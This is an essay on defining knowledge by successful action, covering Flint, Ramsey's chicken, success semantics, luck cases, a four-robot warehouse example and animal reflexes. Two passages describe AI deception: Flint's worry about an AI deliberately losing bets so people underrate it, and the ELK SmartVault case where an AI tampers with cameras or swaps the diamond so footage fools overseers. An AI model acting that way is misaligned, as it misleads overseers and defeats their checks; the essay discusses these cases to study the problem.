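# Luck, fixed reflexes and lookup tables as counterexamples to defining knowledge by successful action

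## Defining knowledge by successful action

Under an action-based definition of knowledge, a system knows a fact when something in it makes its actions succeed in a way that depends on that fact. Someone who knows where the cookies are goes to the right cupboard, and would go to a different one if the cookies were there instead. Philosophers who hope to explain minds in physical terms have worked on versions of this idea for about a century. Some AI safety researchers have also adopted it, because it applies to animals and machines that cannot describe what they know, or whose descriptions nobody has good reason to trust.

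The main objection to this view is that a system can succeed without seeming to know much. A blind guess is sometimes right. A fixed response can suit the one place where a machine works, and a system can look up the right answer in a stored list without understanding the question. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have proposed several conditions that might exclude such cases, most of them about what would have happened if things had been different. Whether these conditions work also matters in practice, because it bears on whether a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, knows anything if it has only memorized those examples.

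### Finding knowledge without asking

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, asked in the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021) what it could mean for knowledge to accumulate in a region of a closed physical system. The region might be part of a brain, a sheet of parchment or a bank of computer memory. Flint wanted a test that an observer could apply to the matter in the region without first knowing which parts of the system are agents or beliefs.

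In a comment on the opening essay, Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), a reader proposed an easier test, by which a system knows a fact if it answers a suitable question correctly or would bet heavily on the fact. Flint accepted this as a good measure where it can be used, but he worried that an AI system might lose bets on purpose so that people underrate it, then exploit their mistake later. He gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that had built a sophisticated model of human psychology. An owner who learned of the model might well switch the machine off, even if it had never acted on the model, but would be less alarmed if it had only stored some videos of people. Flint therefore wanted to examine a machine's internals directly, though he granted that this may turn out to be impossible.

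The contrast between the model and the videos is also a problem for the most obvious physical definition of knowledge, which equates it with correlation. Information theory measures correlation as mutual information. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, an observer needs three yes-or-no questions to find it. If the state of some region determines the object's place, no questions remain, and that region has three bits of mutual information with the object's position. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is roughly the average number of questions needed to determine X, and H(X|Y) is the number still needed after seeing Y.

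Nearly everything scores well by this measure. Light bounces off the objects in a room and leaves tiny traces in whatever it strikes, so an ordinary rock carries a great deal of information about its surroundings. Flint also tried counting only information in digital form, such as the bits in a computer's memory. That excludes the rock, but a computer that stores all its camera footage still has at least as much mutual information with the world as one that builds a model from the same footage. Processing the footage cannot increase the mutual information and usually reduces it, because a model leaves out most of the detail. Yet most people would say that knowledge increases when the computer turns the footage into a model.

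### Knowledge as what makes action effective

In a later essay, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint turned from information to its use. His candidate definition of knowledge was "that which precipitates effective goal-directed action". Under this definition, an observer who sees something act effectively towards a goal may conclude that knowledge is present. Flint remarked that he had been judging his earlier candidates by this informal standard all along, but it still had to be made precise.

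He began with a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and must send it a message, with only enough power for one transmission. At first the computer has no information about where the satellite is, and its chance of eventually succeeding is about the same wherever the satellite is. It then collects noisy radio signals and combines them into an estimate of the satellite's position. Just before it transmits, it will do very well if the estimate is right and badly otherwise. So as the computer learns, its performance depends more and more on one particular arrangement of the world.

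That sounds backwards, since people usually think knowledge makes them more flexible, but Flint's second case shows how both can be true. A young adult from a community without technology learns to use a search engine and immediately copes better with food, housing and health care in many possible worlds. But the same person now does worse in any world where search engines give false answers. From these cases, Flint tentatively proposed measuring knowledge by how sensitive a system's expected performance is to the arrangement of its environment, which one could test by suddenly moving the system into another environment.

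The measure gives the right result for a data recorder, which stores information without acting on it. Flint compared two go-karts. One watches the bend ahead and plans its turn. The other drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects a little and carries on, while storing all its sensor readings on a disk. The second has more mutual information with the track, but its recordings don't affect how it drives, so by this measure it has less knowledge than the first.

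Strictly speaking, the measure detects commitment. A tracker locked onto the wrong patch of sky has committed its one transmission just as firmly as one that has found the satellite. Flint's answer was that a well-designed mechanism will commit to the arrangement that actually holds, and the word "effective" in his definition is meant to capture this. The definition doesn't specify how a system must become effective.

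### Ramsey's chicken and success semantics

Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched this idea long before the worry about AI, in his contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. He considered what it could mean to say that a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous. The chicken has no words for poison, but after unpleasant experiences with such caterpillars it leaves them alone. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is tied to poison because leaving the caterpillars alone is useful if and only if they are poisonous. If they aren't, the chicken gives up a good meal. More generally, any actions that are useful if and only if *p* is the case might count as a belief that *p*, and the belief is true if *p*.

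Ramsey thought an exact analysis of this would be very difficult, and he moved on quickly because he was mainly interested in beliefs that people express in words or other symbols. But he continued to link belief with action. In a 1929 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) discusses, he described a belief as a "map by which we steer".

Later philosophers developed the chicken example into a general theory called success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, recounts how J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's suggestion to every belief. For Whyte, a belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and the belief's content is the condition that guarantees that the action fulfils the desire. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard has that content because the actions it leads to succeed when the cookies are there. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's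 Principle Re-Situated*, stress that this must hold whatever the desire. Someone may want to eat the cookies, hide them or avoid them, and the condition for success common to all these cases is that the cookies are in the cupboard. They also warn against reading the principle as a definition of truth. It is a theory of what a belief is about, and so of what would make it true.

The theory faces two persistent objections. The first is that an action usually rests on several beliefs, so no single belief can guarantee success. Defenders reply that the same belief combines with different beliefs in many different actions, and that comparing all these actions isolates its contribution, much as one solves simultaneous equations. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that all of a person's beliefs about the cookies may be true and the cupboard may still be locked. Whyte answered that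 a person who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, and this belief is false when the cupboard is locked. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If the extra belief is merely whatever a person needs to be motivated to act, its truth does not guarantee success, because people often act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding. If it is defined as the belief whose truth would guarantee success, the theory is empty.

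Dokic and Engel tried another solution, which appeals to beliefs that an agent holds only implicitly. Drinking from a glass would justify an agent in judging that the glass was not glued to the table. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that this works only after a success. When an agent fails to drink because of an unnoticed hole in the flask, the failure does not justify judging that there was no hole, so no false implicit belief explains the failure. This objection looks right. It means that neither true belief nor knowledge guarantees success, since someone who knows that there was water in the flask this morning can still fail to get a drink from it.

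Success semantics also falls short of what Flint wanted, because it assigns contents to beliefs, including false ones, which nobody would call knowledge. Ramsey's formula also does not mention how the behaviour arose. A chicken that avoided the caterpillars out of a random dislike of their colour would act in a way that is useful under exactly the same condition as the chicken with the unpleasant memories. An action-based definition of knowledge keeps Ramsey's link between action and fact, but it needs something more to distinguish these two birds, if they differ in what they know.

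### Why eliciting latent knowledge needs a definition

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many devices to protect a diamond. A trained predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people will like. Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage will still look fine. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. But two reporters would do equally well on the cases that people can check.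 One translates the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms, and the other reports what a human would believe after watching the footage. They give different answers only when the footage fools people.

Calling the first reporter honest and the second dishonest requires a way to tell what the predictor knows without relying on either reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues infer this knowledge from success. They argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted so accurately what the camera would show. In their main test case, they assume a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, where the tampering has to appear somewhere among the variables. But they allow that a real predictor will be messier and might exploit simple heuristics or correlations. If it predicted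 the footage through such a shortcut, it might have no knowledge of the tampering to report, in which case a reporter that failed to mention the tampering would not be hiding anything. Accurate prediction is therefore good evidence of knowledge only if one can rule out ways of predicting accurately without it.

### Too narrow and too wide

A definition of knowledge can fail by excluding cases that are knowledge or by including cases that are not. Flint rejected his own action-based definition because it excluded a case that seemed to be knowledge. He imagined a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. By that definition, no knowledge accumulated on board. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship could have watched an accurate map take shape, and it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge just because nobody used it.

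A natural reply is that the map could have guided the ship if it had survived. Flint answered by supposing that the ship is heading, unknown to its crew, into a storm that will certainly destroy it. But we can still ask what a navigator would do with the map in a situation without the storm. Dokic and Engel make the corresponding move for beliefs, saying that success semantics concerns the actions to which beliefs would lead and not only those that people actually perform. If the action-based definition likewise counts possible actions, the sunken map is no longer a clear counterexample.

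A reader of Flint's essay noticed a problem with this move. If the map counts as knowledge because someone could have boarded the ship and used it, then the go-kart's disk should count too, because someone could remove it and study the recordings. The reader suggested that the difference is how much computation has to happen before the contents can improve a decision, which is very little for a map and a lot for raw sensor readings. Flint had something similar in mind when he said that by knowledge he meant what is both informative and "action-ready". That makes knowledge a matter of degree, which seems tolerable for maps and recordings.

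An action can also succeed without knowledge. In an example from González de Prado Salas, a traveller believes that the four o'clock train to London leaves at five, but catches it because their watch runs an hour fast. This false belief leads to success by accident. A false belief can also help without any accident, as in David Papineau's example, cited by Dokic and Engel, of people who fight more effectively because they wrongly believe that they will not get hurt. Defenders of success semantics can answer that success across all the actions that might follow from a belief requires the belief to be true, even if a false one sometimes does just as well. The traveller, for example, would do badly by telling a friend with an accurate watch to come at five. This answer again relies on possible actions and situations, this time to rule cases out as knowledge, so the result depends on which of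 them count.

### Four robots and a parcel

A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does from what it observes, however the system implements that rule. The chicken's policy includes leaving a certain kind of caterpillar alone. A possible situation is a way things could have been. For example, the caterpillars might have been harmless, or the satellite might have been on the other side of the sky. A belief or action tracks a fact when it depends on that fact, so that it would change if the fact did.

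A reader of Flint's essay offered a way, borrowed from economics, to connect these ideas. Suppose a medieval smith can choose a separate action for every possible situation, except that he must do the same thing in any two situations he cannot tell apart. If he cannot distinguish two compositions of iron, he has to treat them alike, even if they call for different handling. If someone gives him a sheet of paper whose symbols differ according to the composition, and teaches him to read it, he no longer has to treat them alike. What he does can now depend on the composition of the iron, though it need not, since he might ignore the paper.

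A single action either succeeds or fails, but a policy can be judged by how well it would do across many situations, including ones that never arise. Ramsey had already looked at thinking in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judged a mental habit by how closely the degree of belief it produces matches the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth.

In a simple example, a warehouse has eight doors, numbered 0 to 7, with a parcel behind one of them. A robot may open one door, and it succeeds if it finds the parcel. A code printed next to the doors is a whole number from 0 to 9,999, and its remainder after division by 8 is the number of the right door. For the code 4,571, the remainder is 3, because 8 × 571 = 4,568, so the parcel is behind door 3. Each door is the right one for 1,250 of the 10,000 possible codes.

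Four robots face this task.

- The guesser ignores the code and opens a door at random, which gives it one chance in eight. Today it opens the right door.
- The fixed robot always opens door 3 and does not read the code either. It works in a warehouse whose loading rule sends every parcel to door 3, so every code printed there leaves a remainder of 3.
- The table robot reads the code and looks it up in a stored list. The list has the correct door for 1,000 codes, 125 for each door. For any of the other 9,000 codes the robot picks a door at random.
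- The computing robot reads the code, divides it by 8 and opens the door whose number is the remainder. It can do this for all 10,000 codes.

For a code *c*, the computing robot's policy is π(*c*) = *c* mod 8 and the fixed robot's is π(*c*) = 3. The table robot's policy agrees with *c* mod 8 on its 1,000 stored codes and is random elsewhere, while the guesser's is random everywhere. If the code is 4,571 and the table contains it, all four robots may open door 3 and find the parcel, so someone who watched only that action could not tell them apart.

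## Success by coincidence

In the warehouse, the guesser found the parcel because it happened to pick door 3. That was the right door because the parcel was behind it, but the parcel's position had no influence on the robot's choice. A success is lucky in this sense when the fact that made the action right played no part in producing the action. A lucky success need not be improbable. A robot that guessed between two doors would succeed half the time, and each of those successes would be lucky.

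The guesser clearly doesn't know where the parcel is. Other cases are harder, because the luck can come in well before the action.

### The road to Larissa

Plato raised the problem in the *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC (available in English from the Perseus digital library). Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to Larissa, a city in northern Greece, with one who has never been there but has a right opinion about which road to take. Both get their travellers to the city, so Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that someone with knowledge will always find the way, while someone with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that people with a right opinion will succeed for as long as it stays right. But he adds that opinions tend not to stay, like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away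 unless someone tied them down. He says a true opinion becomes knowledge when its owner ties it down by working out why it is true.

Socrates distinguishes both the guide who knows the road and the guide who has only a right opinion about it from chance, which he does not count as guidance. A traveller who tosses a coin at every fork and arrives in Larissa is lucky. Whether the guide with the right opinion was also lucky depends on where his opinion came from. If it came from a good map, the city's position helped to produce it. If he used a map of another region by mistake, and it happened to show the same turnings, he reached Larissa by coincidence, even though he acted on a true opinion throughout.

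### Whether persistence shows knowledge

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues that knowledge is a state of mind in its own right and not belief with something added, has made a similar point about persistence. *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (Logins, 2021) quotes his example of a burglar who ransacks a house all night, though every hour increases the risk of discovery. A reasonable explanation is that he knew there was a diamond in the house. Suppose he only believed this, because someone had told him the diamond was under the bed when it was in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would still have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed.

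Let *A* stand for searching all night, *K* for knowing on arrival that there is a diamond, and *B′* for believing it truly without knowing it. Williamson claims that Pr(*A* | *K*) is greater than Pr(*A* | *B′*). *Knowledge and belief* (Williamson 2015) gives a second example, in which a reporter knocks on a politician's door and gets no answer. If she knew that he was at home, she will probably keep trying longer than if she only had a true belief, so she has a better chance of getting her interview.

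These examples suggest that persistence might reveal knowledge in a way that a single success cannot. The two burglars may enter the house in the same way, and they behave differently only when one of them finds nothing under the bed.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, accept that people who think again are more likely to give up a belief if it rests on a bad inference. But they argue that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains persistence just as well as knowledge does. Logins answers that surviving scrutiny can mean two things. If it means that the belief is stubborn, the explanation leaves out the many people who know something without being stubborn about it. If it means that the belief is secure against whatever further inquiry might turn up, it may just be a description of knowledge.

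Persistence is imperfect evidence of knowledge, whichever side is right about explanation. Millar (2011) notes that mere true beliefs can stay in place too, and so can false ones. In Bernard Molyneux's variant of the burglar case, which Logins discusses, someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives, but the burglar still searches all night. Persistence is evidence of knowledge only if the obstacles would have stopped someone who lacked that knowledge. This condition matters even more for machines, since a program may repeat an action indefinitely, however often it fails.

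### A stopped clock and a lie about the ice

In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. Suppose the clock stopped at three, and a woman who trusts it looks up at exactly three the next afternoon and gets to an appointment on time. She has good reason for her belief, and its truth helps explain why she is punctual. But the hands would have been in the same place whatever the time was. A stopped clock is right for two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so a glance at a random moment has one chance in 720 of finding it right. If she looked again ten minutes later, she would notice the fault or form a false belief, so a longer test would expose her luck.

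In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, Edmund is skating on a pond and keeps to the edge because a normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is thin and only wants to keep Edmund away from there. The ice in the middle happens to be thin. Hornsby holds that the thinness of the ice is not why Edmund keeps to the edge, even though he correctly believes that the ice is thin and acts on that belief.

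Edmund could skate like this all afternoon without anything shaking his belief. The most obvious test, checking the ice in the middle, would confirm that it was thin. His true belief would guide him exactly as knowledge would. But the ice had no part in producing the belief, since his friend would have told him the same lie if the ice had been thick.

Williamson gives a similar example, in which someone truly believes that a glass contains water, but only because they think they can see the water. The glass is in fact opaque and made to look transparent. Williamson concludes that people can act for the reason that the glass contains water only if they know that it does. Someone who merely believes it acts *as if* they were acting on a known fact. That may be too strict a view of reasons, but an action-based definition of knowledge agrees with him about these two cases. Whatever in Edmund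 makes his action succeed does not depend on the ice.

### Irina's jump

In an example by John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright, a novice figure skater named Irina has the wrong idea of how to do a Salchow, a jump that starts from the back inside edge of one skate and ends on the back outside edge of the other. She also has a neurological fault that affects her movements and her sense of them. Whenever she tries to do the jump as she imagines it, the fault makes her do a real Salchow, and she doesn't notice the difference.

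Bengson and colleagues used the story to argue against philosophers who say that knowing how to do something is just being able to do it, and they also surveyed people about it. According to *One More Twist* (2019), the vast majority of participants judged that Irina was able to do the jump but did not know how to do it. *One More Twist* adds that the story is ambiguous in some respects, so the result may depend on how participants filled in the details. For instance, they might have answered differently if they had imagined that Irina had already landed hundreds of Salchows and had learned from experience that she could land them reliably.

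Irina needed luck only once, when the fault arose. Suppose that 1,000 different faults were equally likely and that only one of them turns her mistaken idea into a Salchow. Her chance of getting that fault was 1 in 1,000. Once she has it, every attempt succeeds, so her chance of landing ten Salchows in a row was also 1 in 1,000. A skater who got a new random fault at every attempt would have only a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of landing ten in a row.

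Irina's luck therefore lies in how she became reliable. A coach who corrected a pupil's movements until they produced a Salchow would be responding to what a Salchow is, but nothing about Salchows influenced Irina's fault. This also makes it harder to decide whether she meets safety, the standard condition against luck, which requires that a system could not easily have gone wrong. Given the fault she has, her next jump could not easily go wrong, but she could easily have had a different one.

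### A perfect record among 1,024 policies

Anyone who tries out many policies and keeps one that works can get a reliable-looking system by luck. Suppose that 1,024 robots each face the same ten choices between two doors, and that each of them chooses at random. The probability that a particular robot gets all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The expected number of robots with a perfect record is therefore 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1. The actual number may be zero or more than one, but the probability that at least one robot gets everything right is

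1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.63.

How much a perfect record shows depends on how the observer came across it. Suppose someone picks a single robot in advance, and it gets all ten choices right. That result is 1,024 times as likely from a robot that can always tell which door is right as from a guesser, so it is strong evidence of ability. Now suppose someone runs all 1,024 robots and presents the best one. If they are all guessing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect record. If one of them has the ability, the chance is 100 per cent. A perfect record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if one of the robots has the ability as if they are all guessing, so it is weak evidence that any of them has it.

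The same search would work with people. Logins mentions someone who guesses, without looking, that the local phone book has exactly 20,547 entries, and is right by luck. Nobody would say this person knew it, but anyone who asked enough people to guess could probably find someone like this.

The remedy is to test the winner again on new choices. If it was guessing, it still has a 1 in 2 chance of getting an eleventh choice right, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten new ones right.

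If the winning robot had stored its answers, repeating the original ten choices would not work as a test. The robot would get them all right again, and this time that would not be a coincidence, because the searcher kept it for having been right about those doors. The facts about the doors have influenced which policy is in use, but this influence extends only to the ten choices in the test. Training a neural network is also a search, though a guided one, for a policy that succeeds on a set of examples. A perfect record on those examples is therefore weak evidence of how the network will do on others.

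### Whether truth explains success

Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, examines what makes a success a coincidence as part of a dispute about truth. Deflationists hold that calling a belief true only repeats what it says. The belief that snow is white is true just if snow is white. The word "true" is useful for generalizing, as in "everything she said is true", but on their view it does not name a property that explains anything. Inflationists reply that truth explains why people who act on true beliefs tend to get what they want.

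Gamester tests these views with a game show example. The host puts a cheque for a million pounds into box X, and the contestant only has to choose the right box. Alison chooses X and wins. In Bryan's game, someone secretly moves the cheque to box Y, so he chooses X and loses. Someone moves the cheque in Callum's game too, but when he chooses X, an eccentric billionaire in the audience who loves that box is so pleased that she gives him a million pounds.

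A deflationist can explain Alison's success without mentioning truth. She wanted a million pounds and believed that choosing X would get it, so she chose X, and choosing X got her the million pounds. Gamester objects that exactly the same steps explain Callum's success, although his was a coincidence and hers was not. The most anyone can do to explain a coincidence is to explain each of its parts separately. If two strangers look alike, explaining why each looks as they do leaves nothing to add, but if two sisters look alike, separate explanations would leave out the reason for the resemblance. Gamester thinks that the deflationist's explanation of Alison's success is incomplete in the same way, and that an inflationist can supply the missing part, which is that she succeeded by acting on true beliefs.

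Deflationists could add that choosing X made Alison rich because the cheque was there, and made Callum rich because the billionaire loved that box. Gamester answers that this difference in detail is not enough. If Callum had known about the billionaire and chosen X for that reason, his success would have had the same cause but would not have been a coincidence. Coincidence depends on whether the contestant's beliefs match the facts that bring in the money, and deflationists deny that such a match explains anything. They could also appeal to the general pattern that people who act on the belief that *p* tend to succeed when *p* is the case. But on their own view this pattern only sums up the individual explanations, so they cannot use it to complete them.

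A better reply seems to be that the difference between Alison and Callum is a matter of common cause, not truth. In Alison's game, the cheque being in box X both led her to choose that box and made her rich. In Callum's game, it led him to choose X, but his money came from somewhere else. This reply also gives the right result for Edmund. His belief about the ice is true, but the ice matched the lie by pure chance, so acting on a true belief is not enough to make a success more than a coincidence.

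According to *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022), in knowledge a belief fits the world because all went well in the process leading *to* the belief, while in intentional action the world comes to fit a desire because all goes well in the process leading *from* the desire. Edmund's luck came before his belief, and Callum's came after his. An action-based definition of knowledge has to exclude both kinds of luck, which it can do without settling what truth is.

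### Language models that tune compilers

Callum made a good choice for a mistaken reason, but only once. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports that language models can do something similar repeatedly. The experiments, run from late December 2025 to late January 2026, mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check.

In one of the tasks, the model tried to speed up ten small benchmark programs by changing the instructions to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into a form the processor can run. In each of ten rounds, the model read performance measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was slowing the program down, chose one of twelve possible changes and saw the result. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if performance improved, and a hypothesis as successful if the measurements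 changed as predicted. The actions succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the hypotheses 41 per cent.

With one program, for example, the model recommended vectorization, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once. It predicted that the processor would then fail less often to find data in its fastest memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of such failures stayed at about 22.2 per cent. The improvement must have come from something else, probably a process inside the chip that the measurements did not cover.

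A second task, in which the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network and could observe that training directly, gave the opposite result. Its hypotheses succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but its actions only 60 per cent. In one round it correctly blamed unstable training on a change of training method, then chose a remedy that left the network's error at 1.17, up from 0.77.

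Chacón Sartori calls the successes with the compiler epistemic luck, in contrast to success through competence. But he also suggests that the model acted on rules of thumb from its training text, which contains decades of advice about making programs faster. If that is right, "luck" is the wrong word for these successes. People wrote that advice because they had found that the changes worked, so the facts that made the model's choices right also helped produce those choices.

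The model would then resemble Kerry, a quiz contestant in an example by Williamson. Kerry once read a good history of China but has forgotten all about it. When questions on Chinese history come up, answers pop into her head, and she offers them as random guesses. They are all correct because they come from her memory of the book. Kerry is wrong about why she succeeds, but her success is not a coincidence. Williamson suggests that she may know the answers unconsciously.

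Chacón Sartori thinks his figures for the hypotheses could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is not enough to close the 31-point gap in the compiler task. The 72 per cent success rate for actions is more doubtful. In a follow-up test that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, its actions succeeded on average only 33 per cent of the time with five rounds and 20 per cent with ten, and the paper does not explain why these rates are so much lower. It also does not report how often a random change would have made the programs faster. If that rate is about 72 per cent, the model deserves no more credit than a robot that opens a door at random in a warehouse with parcels behind most of them.

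## Fixed reflexes that reach their goals

A robot that opens one of the eight doors at random has a (1/8)¹⁰ chance of finding the parcel every day for ten days, which is less than one in a billion. The fixed robot, which opens door 3 every day without reading the code, will find all ten parcels if the loading rule stays the same. Nobody would call its tenth success a coincidence, even though it takes in no more information about each day's parcel than the random robot does.

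The fixed robot succeeds because the warehouse is stable and the robot's one response fits it. A long record of success is good evidence that the warehouse is stable, but it doesn't show why the response fits. If someone wired eight robots to open one door each and picked the doors at random, on average one of them would be wired to open door 3. That robot would have a perfect record because of a single piece of luck, like Irina's. More often, the response fits because something shaped it to, such as natural selection, training or an engineer who knew the loading rule.

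A fixed reflex is a response that either always occurs or is set off by one cue, as when Flint's go-kart turns after hitting a wall. In either case, the response does not vary with the fact that makes it succeed. This condition matters because behaviour can be fixed with respect to one fact and flexible with respect to another, as it is in the two most famous animal examples.

### The goose and the missing egg

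In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches her neck towards the egg and waddles up to it. When the underside of her bill touches the egg, she slowly draws her neck in and rolls the egg back towards the nest. The egg's shape tends to make it veer off, so she moves her bill from side to side to keep it on course. If it gets away from her, she returns to the nest, notices the egg still outside and starts again.

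If someone takes the egg away after the goose has begun to reach for it, she still draws her bill all the way back to the nest, though the sideways corrections mostly stop because they depend on contact with the egg. Ethologists call a sequence that runs to completion like this a fixed action pattern. The cue that starts it is crude, and many ground-nesting birds will treat other rounded objects as eggs.

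The pull normally succeeds because there is an egg under the goose's bill, but once she has started, she continues even if the egg is gone. Whether she starts does depend on something egg-shaped lying outside the nest. So her behaviour roughly tracks the presence of a stray egg, but not whether she still has hold of it.

Feedback could also explain the empty pull. An online simulation, *Fixed Action Pattern*, models the goose as a control system, which acts to keep some perceived quantity at a target value, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane. When that quantity suddenly disappears, the simulated movement also continues. The empty pull is therefore weak evidence for a programme that runs without feedback, although the simulation does not show that real geese work this way.

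### What the digger wasps did

The other famous example is *Sphex*, a digger wasp that feeds its young on paralysed crickets. In the popular version of the story, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. An experimenter reportedly did this forty times with the same result. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years.

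Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the test in 1879. Fabre repeated it forty times with one wasp, and the other wasps he tried in that colony behaved the same way. But he then tested a second colony of the same species, and after two or three attempts those wasps took hold of the cricket and dragged it straight in. George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, later tested a related wasp on several days. On the first day she went through the routine four times and then took her prey directly into the nest. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book from which he probably took the story described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

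Later studies had equally mixed results. Gerard Baerends got wasps of another genus to repeat the visit up to twenty times before they changed their behaviour, while Walter Teschner found a species that gave up the routine after three or four. In the most systematic test, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps, using up to fifteen different positions for each wasp. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

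The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow so they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest.

The story therefore gives poor support to the claim that insects are mere automata. It is still useful as a counterexample, because twelve of Brockmann's wasps did behave as it says. But a wasp that repeats the visit may still be keeping track of how much food her larva has left, even if she can't take account of having inspected the burrow a minute ago. Keijzer describes how Baerends used a plaster nest in which he could count the caterpillars and change their number. Baerends found that his wasps adjusted the number of caterpillars they brought according to what they had seen on a single inspection, sometimes a day earlier.

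### A rock in a pipe and a mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general test for separating such cases. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

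Their main example is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

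If it chooses left, the chance is only 0.30. Suppose instead that the cheese is usually on the left, so that *q* = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, because setting off to the left then makes it more likely to end up on the right.

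The same method can identify the mouse's goal. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it values its position only as a means to the cheese.

The mouse must have a chance to find out about a change, for instance over repeated trials. If someone moved the cheese for a single trial, a mouse that learns only between trials would go the usual way and miss it. So one failure after a change doesn't show that a system is a mere reflex.

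A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. A policy that a neural network has learned through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, usually fails too. Engineers typically freeze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, after training, so the policy stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects. Some networks are exceptions, because a network can learn during training how to adapt to new circumstances while its weights stay fixed.

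Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict when they count the process that made the system as part of it. The thermostat and its designers then make up an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the machine would cool the room. The network and its training process also make up an agent, because the network would have learned a different policy if it had trained in a different environment.

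The verdict depends on when the imagined change happens. Suppose the warehouse starts sending its parcels to door 5. If it switches tonight, the fixed robot will open door 3 tomorrow and find nothing. If it had switched before an engineer built the robot to suit the loading rule, the robot would now open door 5. We can consider the second case only if we include the engineer as well as the robot. Including the rock's history makes no difference if it rolled into the pipe by accident, but a plumber who chose it from a heap of stones would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe.

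Agency in this sense differs from knowledge, because a system can track a fact without being able to revise how it does so. If someone renumbered the warehouse doors, the computing robot would still divide the code by 8 and go to the wrong door, so by this test it is no more an agent than the thermostat. But while the numbering stays the same, its choice of door varies with the position of each parcel, unlike the fixed robot's.

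### Whose knowledge a reflex expresses

If something has fitted a reflex to the world, the reflex depends on facts, though perhaps only on facts from long ago. Philosophers disagree about whether this dependence gives the reflex any content of its own, and about who, if anyone, has the knowledge.

Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that when an animal learns, an inner state that indicates something about its surroundings comes to control a movement because of what the state indicates. Ramsey's chicken came to turn away at the sight of certain caterpillars because, in its own experience, that sight went with poison. For Dretske, the content of the chicken's inner state therefore helps explain what it does. In an instinct, the connection between state and movement comes from the animal's genes. The goose would pull at rounded objects even if she had never met an egg. Some state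 in her may well indicate an egg, but the fact that it does so doesn't explain why she pulls.

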